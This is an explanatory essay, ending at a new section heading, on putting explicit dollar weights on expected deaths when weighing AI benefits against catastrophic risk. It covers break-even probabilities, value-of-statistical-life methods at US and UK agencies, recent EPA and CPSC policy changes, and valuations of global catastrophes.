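# Setting explicit tradeoff weights between AI benefits and catastrophic risk

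## What a tradeoff weight is and where one is needed

A tradeoff weight is the rate at which a decision-maker trades one outcome against another, such as dollars of benefit against one expected death. Regulators of air pollution, roads and nuclear power have argued over such rates for decades, and the question now arises for AI. Releasing a very capable model may bring large benefits to a great many people, but it may also add a small chance that a great many people die, for example because the model helps someone build a biological weapon. Whoever approves the release accepts some rate of exchange between the two, even if no one writes it down.

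Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) observe in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that companies that make such decisions "necessarily accept some level of risk". Their example is a company that accepts a 0.01% increase in the chance that a malicious actor obtains a biological weapon with the system's help. In 2024, they saw no clear limit at any company on the likelihood and severity of harm it was willing to accept. "Frontier AI" in the title means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which then included GPT-4 and Claude 3. Newer models have since surpassed both.

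### The break-even probability

In this field, risk means the likelihood and severity of a harm taken together. The usual way to combine them is to multiply each possible outcome by its probability and add the results, which gives the expected value. Suppose a dam has a 1% chance, over its lifetime, of a collapse that kills 1,000 people, and a 2% chance of a lesser failure that kills 50. The expected toll is 10 deaths from the collapse plus 1 from the lesser failure, or 11 in all, although by far the most likely outcome is that nobody dies.

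Cost-benefit analysis compares options by adding up their benefits and costs in money. To include eleven expected deaths, someone must first decide how many dollars to count for each. Government agencies mostly use a standard figure, the value of a statistical life, which the next section examines. This section uses a letter in its place.

Let B be the benefit of going ahead in dollars, N the number of people a disaster would kill, v the dollar weight on each expected death, and p the chance of disaster that the decision adds. The expected harm is p × N × v, and setting it equal to B gives the break-even probability:

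p = B / (N × v)

If the decision adds less risk than that, the benefit is larger than the expected harm. If the dam brings $200 million in benefits and we ignore the lesser failure, then with v at a round $10 million, the break-even chance of collapse is $200 million divided by $10 billion, or 2%. The actual chance is 1%, so the dam's benefit exceeds its expected harm. Someone who weights each death at $30 million gets a break-even chance of about 0.7% and would reject the same dam.

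The formula rests on several assumptions. It gives the thousandth death the same weight as the first, which many people reject for very large disasters. It treats B as already net of every other cost. And p is the absolute increase in risk, which is easy to confuse with the relative increase. The "0.01% increase" in the bioweapon example could mean that a 1% chance becomes 1.01%, or that it grows by one part in ten thousand to 1.0001%. The additional expected deaths differ by a factor of a hundred.

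A weight matters most when the two sides of the decision are measured in different units. Suppose the dam also prevents floods that would otherwise kill an expected 5 people. Those 5 lives justify a 0.5% chance of killing 1,000 at any value of v, because v appears on both sides and cancels. In general, if the benefit is M dollars plus L expected lives saved, the break-even probability is M / (N × v) + L / N, and only the first term depends on v. So two people who disagree sharply about the dollar value of a life may agree about a technology whose main benefit is medical but disagree about one whose main benefit is income.

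Analysts often use the same algebra to solve for a different unknown. *Unquantified Benefits* (2022), a post on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, presents break-even analysis as a way to help officials when economists cannot quantify an important benefit of a regulation. The analyst calculates how large the missing number would have to be for the rule's benefits to cover its costs, and the political appointee judges whether it is plausibly that large. With AI, the missing number is usually the probability.

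### Weights that nobody states

Suppose a town council has two dangerous bends in its roads. A crash barrier on the first bend would cost $2 million and prevent an expected 0.4 deaths over its working life, or $5 million per expected death prevented. A barrier on the second would cost $3 million and prevent an expected 0.2 deaths, or $15 million per expected death prevented. The council builds the first and turns down the second. Although nobody at the meeting mentions the value of a life, the council is acting as if preventing an expected death is worth at least $5 million and less than $15 million.

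Suppose the council had done the reverse. It would have paid $15 million per expected death prevented on one road after refusing to pay $5 million on the other, spending a million dollars more to save half as many people. No single weight is consistent with both votes. Each vote can look reasonable on its own, so the inconsistency is hard to see without dividing cost by expected deaths prevented.

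An inferred weight is imprecise, though. Barriers also prevent injuries, they may spoil a view, and perhaps a councillor lives on the second bend. The result of the division reflects all the factors the analyst left out. It gives a bound on the weight implied by the council's behaviour, but it is poor evidence of what any councillor believes.

A decision that creates a danger, rather than removing one, implies an upper bound on the weight. An official who approves the $200 million dam while believing in a 1% chance of 1,000 deaths accepts 10 expected deaths for $200 million, and so acts as if each were worth at most $20 million. By the same division, the implied weight for a company that releases an AI model is at most B / (N × p). A company that never estimates p still makes the trade, but nobody can then calculate the implied weight. The company also collects part of B as revenue, while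 nearly all of the deaths would be among other people. A weight inferred from its behaviour may therefore reflect who gets the benefit and who bears the risk more than how much anyone values a life.

### How a threshold differs

A tradeoff weight is an exchange rate between benefits and harms, while a threshold is a limit on risk. Suppose two dams each carry a 1% chance of collapsing and killing 1,000 people, and one has $200 million of benefits while the other has $50 million. At a weight of $10 million per death, the expected harm of each dam is $100 million, so the analyst approves the first and rejects the second. A rule that no dam may have more than a 1-in-200 chance of collapse excludes both, because benefits no longer affect the decision once the regulator has set the limit.

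A tradeoff weight does enter earlier, when the risk threshold is set. In work on risk thresholds, as Koessler and colleagues point out, "risk" usually covers harm alone, and benefits are considered when someone chooses how much risk is acceptable. The threshold therefore implies a weight. A regulator who turns down the $200 million dam for being just over the 1-in-200 limit gives up $200 million to avoid 5 expected deaths, and so acts as if avoiding each death were worth at least $40 million. Turning down the $50 million dam at the same limit implies only $10 million per death. The same limit thus implies a different weight for every project it stops. That may be acceptable for the sake of a rule that is simple to check, but whoever sets the rule should know that the implied weight varies.

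Some published commitments fall between a threshold and a weight. In 2018 Google promised to proceed with AI applications that carried a material risk of harm only if the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks". Koessler and colleagues read this as a threshold, "albeit a very vague one". It looks more like a weight with the number left out, since "outweigh" has no definite meaning without specifying how much benefit offsets how much harm.

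### Who does this kind of analysis

In the United States the duty comes from Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993. According to Robinson's *Guidance Is Not Enough*, federal agencies have since had to assess the costs and benefits of their major regulations, overseen by the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). A rule is "significant" if, for example, it is likely to affect the economy by $100 million or more a year. OMB's manual for the analysis is Circular A-4, issued in 2003. The Biden administration replaced it with a new version in November 2023, but a January 2025 executive order, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (White House, 2025), directed OMB to revoke that version and reinstate the 2003 text. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2026) cited the 2003 circular as its guidance when it analysed a new rule on gas turbines in January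 2026.

British departments follow *The Green Book (2026)*, the Treasury's appraisal guidance, which the UK government last revised in February 2026. Departments and their arm's-length bodies must use it for proposals that involve significant public spending, and they should also use it to appraise regulations. It recommends a social cost-benefit analysis, which counts effects on the whole of UK society and not only on public finances. Officials must weigh the monetary total alongside effects that nobody can price, such as those on national security. They also calculate "switching values", the values of a key assumption at which the preferred option would no longer be preferred. The break-even probability is a switching value for p.

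Green Book analysts may report a central estimate with a range around it, but the Treasury warns that such ranges often miss tail risks, which are rare but extremely harmful outcomes. A disaster with a 1-in-1,000 chance lies outside a 90% range, so the summary table can omit it even when it accounts for most of the expected harm.

The other feature is whose deaths count. The Green Book covers residents of the United Kingdom, with limited exceptions such as foreign aid. According to *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (Cordes, 2026), US agencies under the 2003 circular focus on citizens and residents and report effects abroad separately. This hardly matters for a road barrier, but if an engineered pandemic killed evenly across the world, only about 4% of the dead would be in the United States and under 1% in Britain. If N counts only residents and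 B stays the same, the break-even probability is roughly 25 times higher for the United States than it would be with a worldwide count, and more than 100 times higher for Britain.

Both manuals govern public bodies, so a private company deciding whether to release a model has no duty under either. They would apply only if a government proposed a rule about such releases.

### Whether to say the number aloud

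For years the EPA put a dollar value on the deaths and illnesses that its air rules prevent. In its gas turbine rule of January 2026, it stopped doing so for ozone and for PM2.5, the fine particles that cause much of the harm from air pollution, saying the old calculations had given people "a false sense of precision". It still estimated compliance costs in dollars. The journalist Umair Irfan reported that Christa Hasenkopf, who runs a clean air programme at the University of Chicago, objected that nobody can compare costs with benefits unless both are in the same unit. The EPA under President Biden had estimated that the PM2.5 standard it tightened in 2024 would bring $46 billion in health benefits by 2032, far more than the cost of compliance.

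W. Kip Viscusi, the economist who helped develop the government's method of pricing health risks, told Planet Detroit that a zero value for expected lives saved was "unprecedented". The EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, answered that the agency still considers lives saved when it sets limits. Zeldin is technically right, because any rule the agency adopts at a cost implies some positive value for the health it protects, even if the agency leaves that value out of its analysis. But an outsider can recover the value only by dividing the cost by the expected deaths prevented. The law firm Arnold & Porter reports in *Cost-Benefit Analysis in Clean Air Act Rulemaking* (2026) that the agency committed to keep quantifying emissions, so the outsider has to find someone else's estimate of the deaths that result from them. In May 2026, Zeldin told congressional appropriators that the agency was working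 on a more precise way to price the benefits (Bloomberg Law, *EPA Crafting New Way to Tally Health Benefit Costs, Zeldin Says*, 2026).

The main arguments for stating weights are consistency, as with the two barriers, and accountability, because published analyses let the public check what an agency traded for what. Bloomberg Law's *Muting Health Costs in Air Rules Eases Deregulation* (2026) stressed the loss of that check in January. Koessler and colleagues add a reason that applies especially to companies, which have strong incentives to decide afterwards that whatever risk they took was acceptable. A number fixed in advance makes that harder, though it also gives them a motive to shade the risk estimate. One objection to stating weights is false precision, which the EPA has raised. Cordes, an economist who reviewed the 2023 draft of Circular A-4 for the budget office, used the same phrase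 about its single discount rate of 1.7%. He recommended a rounder figure with higher and lower alternatives, and that seems right for weights too, since doubt about a number is a reason to publish a range. The other objection is that pricing lives is offensive, which a range doesn't address. Some people who take offence would accept a better number, but others think nobody should trade some harms for money at any rate, and they want a threshold.

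## How agencies put a dollar value on mortality risk

The dollar weight on an expected death usually comes from what people will pay to make their own lives slightly safer. Suppose fumes from a chemical plant give each of 100,000 nearby residents a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying this year, so that one death is expected among them. If residents would pay an average of $142 each for a filter that removes the risk, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call that sum the value of a statistical life, or VSL. It also equals the average payment divided by the reduction in each person's risk, or $142 / 0.00001.

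The life is "statistical" because nobody knows whose it is, or whether anyone will die at all. If the residents' risks are independent, there is a 37% chance that nobody dies this year and a 26% chance that two or more do. In *Mortality Risk Valuation*, the EPA warns that the figure is not what anyone would pay to prevent a particular person's certain death. EPA rules typically change a person's yearly risk of death by at most 1 in 1,000, and the multiplication is only meant for changes of about that size, since someone who would pay $142 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 risk probably doesn't have $14.2 million to avoid certain death.

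The name causes so much confusion that in 2010 the agency proposed replacing it with "value of mortality risk", expressed per "micro-risk", a one-in-a-million chance of dying. On that scale, $14.2 million becomes $14.20. The arithmetic is the same, and the old name is still in use.

### Wages and surveys

Most estimates of the VSL come from the labour market. Economists compare the pay of workers whose jobs carry different death rates, after adjusting for factors such as education and experience. If jobs with an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of death per year pay $1,420 more per year than otherwise similar jobs, then 10,000 such workers together receive an extra $14.2 million for one additional expected death.

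Wage studies are attractive because they use the pay that people actually accept for risky work. Their main weakness is that the pay premium for danger is hard to isolate. A roofer's job differs from a clerk's in its weather, hours and physical strain, and some of the extra pay is for those. Researchers also tend to assign each worker the average death rate of an industry or occupation, which may be far from the risk the worker faces or perceives. The EPA (2024) admits that the wage estimates behind its figure "may be subject to considerable measurement error".

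In a stated-preference survey, the alternative to using wage data, researchers describe a small reduction in risk and ask respondents what they would pay for it. Surveys can cover people and dangers that wage data miss, such as cancer among the retired. But respondents don't actually have to pay, and people are bad at thinking about tiny probabilities. Suppose respondents offer $142 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk and only $200 to remove one twice as large. The first answer implies a VSL of $14.2 million and the second $10 million. Answers like these are common, so the result depends partly on the size of the risk researchers ask about.

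The EPA's figure is based on 26 estimates that economists published between 1974 and 1991, 21 from wages and five from surveys. In 2022 dollars, the estimates range from $1.34 million to $30.23 million. The wage estimates average about $11.7 million and the survey estimates $6.2 million, so the choice of method nearly doubles the result. Two of the economists, Kniesner and Leeth, applied wage methods to three countries and got $1.34 million for the United States, $7.39 million for Australia and $17.02 million for Japan. Gaps that large are unlikely to reflect real differences in how much people cared about dying. The EPA fits a probability distribution to all 26 estimates and uses its mean, $10.7 million, with a standard deviation of $7.2 million.

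People have less choice about the air they breathe than about the jobs they take. The EPA lists eight features that affect how people see a risk, including whether it is voluntary and whether it is catastrophic. It does not adjust the dollar value for either feature, because its scientific advisers found too little evidence to support an adjustment. The agency therefore values a death in a disaster the same as a death in an ordinary accident.

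### Inflation, incomes and the current figures

The US Department of Transportation (DOT) uses $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, according to its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), whose table of values took effect in March 2026. The figure for 2012 was $9.1 million. The department did not find that people had become 56% more afraid of dying. It applies a formula:

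new VSL = old VSL × growth in prices × (growth in real income)^e

The exponent e is the income elasticity, the percentage by which the VSL rises when real income rises by 1%. Consumer prices rose by about 40% between 2012 and 2025, which raises $9.1 million to roughly $12.8 million. Growth in real earnings accounts for the rest of the increase.

How much the VSL should change with income is less certain than the formula implies. The EPA has used income elasticities of 0.08, 0.40 and 1.0. If real incomes grow by 12% over a decade, the VSL rises by about 1% with the lowest elasticity and 12% with the highest.

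The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) uses a central value of $14.1 million for deaths in 2026, with a low value of $6.6 million and a high one of $21.5 million, all in 2025 dollars (Kearsley 2026, *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*). HHS started from a midpoint of $9.0 million for 2013 and updated it with an elasticity of 1. The EPA's $10.7 million is in 2022 dollars, and inflation alone brings it to nearly $12 million in 2025 dollars.

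British transport officials instead use a "value of preventing a fatality", published in the Department for Transport's *TAG data book*. It is between £2 million and £3 million at recent prices, or roughly a fifth to a quarter of the American figure. Lower incomes explain part of the gap. Average income in Britain is around two-thirds of the American level, so an income elasticity of 1 would reduce $14.2 million to about $9.5 million, still some three times the British value. Much of the remaining gap is probably due to method, since the British figure is based on surveys from the 1990s and the US DOT relies only on wage studies. The OECD's *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment* gives separate estimates for the United States, the European Union and groups of richer and poorer countries, so a worldwide analysis must first choose whose value to use.

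### Deaths or years of life

A VSL gives the same weight to the death of a child and the death of a 90-year-old, while a value per life-year gives more weight to the child's death. HHS derives its value per life-year by dividing its VSL by the remaining life expectancy of a 40-year-old, the average age in the studies it uses. That is 40.7 years, or 23.1 after HHS discounts later years at 3% a year. Dividing $14.1 million by 23.1 gives $611,000 per life-year. At a 7% discount rate, the 40.7 years become 13.7, which gives $1.03 million per life-year. The higher rate raises the value of a life-year because HHS spreads the same total over fewer discounted years.

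Whether an agency values lives or years of life can change a decision. At $611,000 per discounted year, preventing the death of someone with five years left is worth about $2.8 million, and preventing the death of a child with 70 years left is worth about $17.8 million. With a VSL, preventing either death is worth $14.1 million. HHS also publishes a value of $726,000 for a year in full health, which analysts use for illness as well as death.

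The EPA recommends against life-years as a default because the method assumes that every year is worth the same, when someone with few years left may value each one more. The evidence on age is mixed. Several wage studies find that the VSL peaks in middle age, while other studies find that willingness to pay rises with age. One survey found a 20% drop after 70, but it was not statistically significant. In 2003 the EPA applied a "senior discount" to people over 65 in an analysis of air pollution, and agencies stopped trying to make such adjustments after the political outcry.

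### The children's figure

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), by contrast, raised the value for the young. Its *Notice of Availability of Final Guidance for Estimating Value per Statistical Life* (2024) set the VSL at $13 million for adults and $26 million for children, in 2023 dollars. Commissioners approved the guidance by three votes to two (CPSC, 2024).

The CPSC argued that wage studies provide no information about children, who have no jobs and control little money. It instead used surveys of what parents would pay to reduce risks to their children and to themselves. Five publications put the ratio of the child amount to the adult amount between 1.2 and 2.9, and the commission chose 2. A rule that prevents ten children's deaths a year would then have annual benefits of $260 million instead of $130 million, which is enough to change the result of the cost-benefit analysis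 for many product rules. Earlier analyses of window-blind cords and furniture that tips over had used the higher values only as a check on the main result.

A new majority reversed the policy in February 2026. In its *Withdrawal of Final Guidance for Estimating Value per Statistical Life* (2026), Federal Register document 2026-03655, the CPSC said the evidence consisted of only four surveys, some of them of parents in places such as Milan and Orlando. The surveys asked about illness, not the injuries that consumer products cause. The commission also objected that the value assigned to a child would halve on the 18th birthday. Courts had thrown out its rule on window coverings in 2023 after finding arithmetic mistakes in the cost-benefit analysis, and it warned that they might also strike down rules that used the figure. It suggested that doubling the value looked like a way of inflating benefits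 to justify rules. The CPSC's announcement (2026) also called the policy "double-counting the lives of children", which is wrong because a higher weight does not count any death twice.

Viscusi had told the CPSC in 2023 that there was "no sound rationale" for the plan. Lisa Robinson of Harvard, who co-wrote the review the commission relied on, was milder. She supported treating children separately, at least as a sensitivity analysis, and proposed methods that would let the value change gradually with age.

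The complaint about thin evidence is fair. But a single VSL also assumes that reducing a child's risk is worth the same as reducing an adult's, and all five publications found a higher value for children, although some of the differences were not statistically significant. Under the 2003 Circular A-4, agencies should value children's risks at least as highly as adults'. Reporting the result both ways, as Robinson proposed, would have given the public more information than either policy.

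### Why the EPA stopped pricing deaths from air pollution

The EPA made a more drastic change in January 2026, when it stopped assigning a dollar value to deaths from PM2.5 and ozone in a routine revision of emission limits for new combustion turbines, most of which generate electricity. The agency's 2024 proposal had estimated up to $670 million in long-term health benefits from cutting the two pollutants, according to E&E News' *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule*. *Counting the Benefits of Clean Air Regulations*, in Issues in Science and Technology, notes that the final standards were weaker. The EPA's new analysis described the health effects only in words, but put industry's net savings at between $33.8 million and $87.0 million over 2025 to 2032, at a 3% discount rate.

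The EPA's most prominent reason was false precision, but its argument had several parts. For many rules, analysts had multiplied tons of pollution by a national average benefit per ton. A ton of emissions does more damage upwind of a city than in a desert, and the EPA argued that the average hid this difference and magnified the uncertainty. It also doubted the benefits of cleaning air that already meets national standards, and objected that PM2.5 and ozone supplied most of the benefits even in rules aimed at other pollutants. Business groups had made that last objection for years, Jeff Holmstead of the law firm Bracewell (2026) told the New York Times.

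The dispute is mostly over how many deaths a ton of pollution causes. None of these reasons concerns the VSL, except a passing mention of "mortality valuation" in a list of uncertainties.

Hubbell and Krupnick (2026) replied in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, written for Resources for the Future, a Washington research institute. Hubbell once led the EPA team that built its benefits software, so he is defending his own work, though the National Academies and several panels of outside scientists had reviewed the methods. The software already reports uncertainty ranges for both deaths and their dollar value. Hubbell and Krupnick argue that a national air standard is a policy choice and that people can still be harmed by pollution below it. Expert reviews have supported a roughly straight-line relationship between PM2.5 and mortality, with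 no safe threshold. They defend counting side benefits by citing the 55 mph speed limit of 1974, which Congress passed to save fuel and which also reduced road deaths. They see no reason to ignore those lives because the law had another purpose.

Their most damaging point is that the EPA went on publishing compliance costs, which are also uncertain, with only six lines on that uncertainty and no numerical range. An agency that drops only the uncertain benefits biases the comparison towards weaker rules. Robinson argues that even a range as wide as $500 million to $1 billion is more useful than no figure. Viscusi objected to both the EPA's implicit zero and the CPSC's doubling because he wanted agencies to keep to the value that the evidence supports.

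The EPA has a point about benefit-per-ton averages. Its doubts about very clean air would justify showing separately how much of the benefit falls below the national standard, as earlier analyses did, but not leaving out the whole amount.

The legal effect is smaller than headlines about lives worth "zero dollars" implied. As Arnold & Porter explain, the Clean Air Act tells the EPA to base turbine limits on the best available technology, taking its cost into account, and courts have never required a comparison with monetized health benefits. The stakes in this rule were also modest, with a net cut of 15 to 296 tons of nitrogen oxides in 2032, but they are much larger in other rules. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* (Fann, Mork and Hubbell, November 2026) estimates that finished and proposed rollbacks of vehicle and power plant standards would cause 95,000 premature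 deaths between 2032 and 2050. It values the health benefits lost from the power plant rollback alone at more than double the cost savings the EPA estimated.

### Can money and lives be compared at all?

In *Priceless* (2004), the economist Frank Ackerman and the law professor Lisa Heinzerling reject the whole procedure. They argue that a life has no price. Nobody may buy the right to kill a person, and calling the victim "statistical" means only that we don't know in advance who will die. They also object to applying a price from one setting to another. A miner who takes a dangerous job for higher pay has at least agreed to something, while a child downwind of a power station has agreed to nothing and receives none of the money the owner saves by polluting.

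This second complaint applies to the theory behind cost-benefit analysis. A policy passes if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. The winners don't have to pay, as the EPA acknowledges, and losers who die could not receive the money.

Viscusi replies in *Pricing Lives* (2018) and earlier work that the VSL has usually made governments more protective. In the early 1980s, federal safety officials proposed that employers label hazardous chemicals. They valued each death by lost earnings and medical costs, and the White House budget office rejected the rule as too expensive. Viscusi recalculated the benefits with a VSL, which was about ten times higher, and found that they exceeded the costs. The Reagan administration then let the rule go ahead.

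That is a good answer to the objection that pricing lives devalues them. The VSL also suits decisions like the council's choice between two crash barriers, where officials must divide a budget among many small risks. It is much less suited to cases like the child downwind, where a decision imposes a new danger on someone who never agreed to it. The surveys measure what people would pay to remove a risk, and the CPSC deliberately excluded from its review studies of what they would accept as compensation for bearing one. When researchers measure both amounts, the second is typically higher. Wage studies do measure payments for accepting danger, but only among people who took the job. The standard VSL is therefore probably too low for new risks imposed without consent, and nobody has a well-supported estimate of how much too low.

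### Whose willingness to pay

People's willingness to pay depends on their income. If the VSL rises in step with income, a person with half the average income has half the average VSL, and a regulator who strictly followed individual preferences would put polluting plants where poor people live. US agencies avoid this by using one figure for everybody. The EPA's science advisers endorsed raising the VSL as the country grows richer but advised against adjusting it for income differences between people.

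Cass Sunstein, the legal scholar who oversaw federal regulation under President Obama, has argued that a uniform VSL can hurt poor people, even though it seems to treat them as equals. Suppose a rule removes a 1-in-100,000 risk and adds $100 to each household's water bill. At a VSL of $14.2 million, the benefit is $142 per person, so the rule passes. But a poor customer who lives alone and would pay only $60 to avoid the risk is $40 worse off, and might prefer to spend the $100 on food or heating. Sunstein accepts that the argument depends on who pays. If the water company's shareholders bear the cost, the same customer gains $60 worth of safety for free, so a high uniform VSL helps them.

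The uniform value applies only within a country, however. If the weight on each death is proportional to income (an elasticity of 1), a death in a country with a tenth of American income counts for $1.4 million. Average income worldwide is about a sixth of the American level, so for a disaster that killed evenly across the world, this method would raise the break-even probability about sixfold compared with using the American figure for everyone. A single worldwide value avoids that result, but an analyst has to choose it on ethical grounds, because people in different countries would pay very different amounts to reduce their risk of death.

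## Valuing disasters that could kill millions or everyone

The simplest way to extend the VSL to a disaster is to multiply it, unchanged, by the yearly chance of the disaster and the number of people it would kill. The result is the most that a government should spend each year to remove the risk. Martin Rees, then Britain's Astronomer Royal, did this for asteroids in a 2015 newspaper interview, and Boslough (2019) reconstructs his assumptions. An asteroid big enough to kill a billion people hits Earth every few million years. If each life is worth several million dollars and recovery costs another ten years of world output, the expected loss is about $1 billion a year.

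Richard Posner, a US appeals court judge, applied cost-benefit analysis to human extinction in *Catastrophe* (2004), and *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) counts him among the first to do so. One of his cases was the possibility, which physicists thought extremely unlikely, that a particle collider could create matter that would destroy the Earth. With six billion people alive, a 1-in-a-billion chance of that comes to about six expected deaths, or $85 million at today's value of $14.2 million per death. A collider would fail the test if its net benefits, before counting this risk, were smaller than that. Posner thought such calculations useful even when the probability is little better than an informed guess.

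Jason Matheny made a more formal estimate in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007), for a hypothetical programme to find and deflect dangerous asteroids. The Lifeboat Foundation reports his result as about $2.50 per year of life saved, counting future generations. According to RealClearScience's *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?* (2020), he also found that ordinary VSLs would justify spending $16 billion to $32 billion a year even if humanity were expected to die out within a generation anyway. That is at least 16 times Rees's figure. Both used the same kind of multiplication, so the difference must come from the inputs.

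Newberry (2021), in *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*, updated Matheny's work by evaluating the search that astronomers actually carried out, which cost about $600 million. Before the search, the chance that an asteroid between 1 and 10 km wide would hit the Earth within a century was about 1 in 5,000. Newberry assumed that such an impact would kill 1.9 billion people and that early warning would give a 1-in-20 chance of preventing those deaths. The search therefore saved an expected 19,000 lives at about $31,600 each. The 1-in-20 figure is a placeholder, but at a VSL of $14.2 million the search would be worth its cost even if the true chance were 400 times smaller.

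### Shulman and Thornley's case for spending more

Asteroids are an easy case because astronomers can estimate how often they hit. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2025), apply the multiplication to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people and take their main probabilities from the philosopher Toby Ord, who estimates the risk over the next century at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If the three risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95), or about 17%. At a constant rate, that is about 1.85% per decade. Since a catastrophe would kill at least five of every nine people, the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the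 chance of dying in a car accident.

Ord's figures don't quite fit the definition. His 10% for AI is too high because it is the chance of an existential catastrophe, which includes a permanent loss of human control that most people might survive. His 3% for pandemics is too low because it leaves out pandemics that kill billions but from which humanity recovers.

The measures they propose include better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, safer laboratories, arms control and research on AI safety. They also include a "Nucleic Acid Observatory", which would look for new pathogens in waterways and wastewater. The listed costs come to $319.6 billion over ten years, which Shulman and Thornley round up to $400 billion. They judge that the package would reduce the chance of a global catastrophe that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit then follows in four steps:

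- A cut of 0.1 points in the chance of catastrophe, times 5/9, lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
- Across 330 million people, that prevents 181,500 expected deaths.
- At $7 million each, the bottom of the DOT's range for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- If the government pays everything at the start and the whole benefit arrives ten years later, discounting at 7% a year leaves $646 billion.

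So the package passes on deliberately cautious assumptions. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is a better estimate of the reduction, which raises the ratio of benefits to costs above 5. Also using the DOT's central VSL of $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate raises the ratio above 20. The calculation ignores foreigners, and about 80% of the American life-years saved belong to people who were alive in 2025. The benefit to those people, $517 billion, is enough to cover the cost. Shulman and Thornley conclude that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies far more spending, even without counting future generations.

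Shulman and Thornley calculate the benefit from the 0.1 points, not the 17%. The 0.1 points is their judgement that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every 1,000 worlds like ours. On their cautious figures, the package breaks even at about 0.06 points. The 17% matters indirectly, because someone who thinks the danger is smaller will expect the same measures to remove less of it. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* repeats the method with results from a 2022 forecasting tournament. The "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction, put the chance by 2100 of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity at 2.13%, while the domain experts said 12%. With the superforecasters' numbers, cutting all catastrophic risk up to 2050 by 1% of its size is worth about $44 billion to the United States. Shulman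 and Thornley's 0.1 points is about 5.4% of their estimate of the risk for the decade, and a cut of that proportion would be worth some $240 billion, well short of $400 billion. The forecast-based figure is a lower bound, though, since it assumes that each catastrophe kills only 10% of people.

A favourable average can also hide items that would fail on their own. Nearly $300 billion of the listed cost is for biological risks, while only $10 billion is for AI, which accounts for more than half of Ord's total risk estimate. If the observatory, at about $122 billion, supplied only a tenth of the package's benefit, or $65 billion, the package would still pass, but the government would be $57 billion better off without the observatory. Officials would therefore want an estimate for each item, which is much harder to produce than one for the whole package. This objection is strongest against the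 cautious version of the calculation, because if the average ratio is above 20, an item has to be more than 20 times worse than average to fail.

Smaller countries have a weaker case for acting alone. Britain has 69 million people and a lower value per prevented death (about $3.3 million), so it would gain only about $65 billion from the package, a sixth of the package's cost, if the other assumptions stayed the same. Shulman and Thornley answer that countries can share the cost.

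### Why the multiplication fails for large risks

Nobody has observed what people pay to escape a large chance of death from a global disaster. The VSL is estimated from much smaller risks, and scaling it up gives impossible amounts. A VSL of $14.2 million implies that every American would pay $142,000 to remove a 1% chance of death and $1.42 million to remove a 10% chance, but US output is only about $90,000 per person per year. Martin and Pindyck (2020) point out in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* that a VSL applied to a whole population can easily exceed the value of the next 40 years of national output.

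Hugonnier and colleagues used American data on health and insurance spending to estimate what people would give up to avoid certain death, the value of life "at gunpoint". They found $447,000, compared with a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $8.4 million from the same data. The gap between what people would pay and what they would accept as compensation also becomes extreme when death is certain, since there may be no sum large enough to make someone accept it.

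Whether a value of a statistical life (VSL) is suitable depends on how much a policy changes each person's risk, and a policy against a huge disaster may change it very little. Shulman and Thornley's package reduces an American's chance of death by about 1 in 1,800 over ten years, which is within the range the EPA considers suitable for a VSL, so this objection doesn't apply to their calculation. It would apply to a decision that raised everyone's chance of death by 5%.

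Economists fix the method by measuring losses in utility, a numerical measure of how well off someone is. A dollar matters more to a poor person than to a rich one, so as people pay more to avoid a risk, each further dollar reduces their utility by more. Martin and Pindyck use a standard formula in which a parameter η sets how quickly this happens. With η = 2, the utility of consuming C is −1/C. Set a person's normal lifetime consumption at 1, so that utility is −1 and a small change in consumption changes utility by about the same amount. Across studies, the VSL averages around seven times lifetime consumption, so death lowers utility by 7 units, from −1 to −8. A living person who consumes one-eighth of the normal amount also has a utility of −8, so death is as bad as losing 87.5% of one's consumption.

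Someone facing a 5% chance of death has an expected utility of 0.95 × (−1) + 0.05 × (−8), or −1.35. A person with no such risk who consumes 74% of the normal amount is equally well off, so the most anyone would give up to remove the risk is 26%. Simple multiplication gives 5% × 7, or 35%. The gap grows with the risk:

| Chance of death removed | Share of lifetime consumption by simple multiplication | Share by Martin and Pindyck's formula (η = 2) |
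|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 5% | 35% | 26% |
| 10% | 70% | 41% |
| 50% | 350% | 78% |
| 100% | 700% | 88% |

At 1%, the two methods give nearly the same result. The $142,000 is more than a year's output per person, but it is only about 7% of lifetime consumption, and someone could pay it over several decades. By 10%, the simple method is badly wrong.

Martin and Pindyck fit the formula to choices about small risks, so its results for very large risks are still extrapolations that depend on the shape of the utility function. With η = 4, certain death is equivalent to losing about 64% of consumption instead of 88%, and many people would say that no loss of income is as bad as everyone dying. A common alternative gives death a utility of zero, adds up the utility of a person's remaining years and converts the total to dollars by dividing by the utility of an extra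 dollar of consumption. Charles Jones took this approach in his estimate of how much to spend on AI safety.

### Several disasters at once

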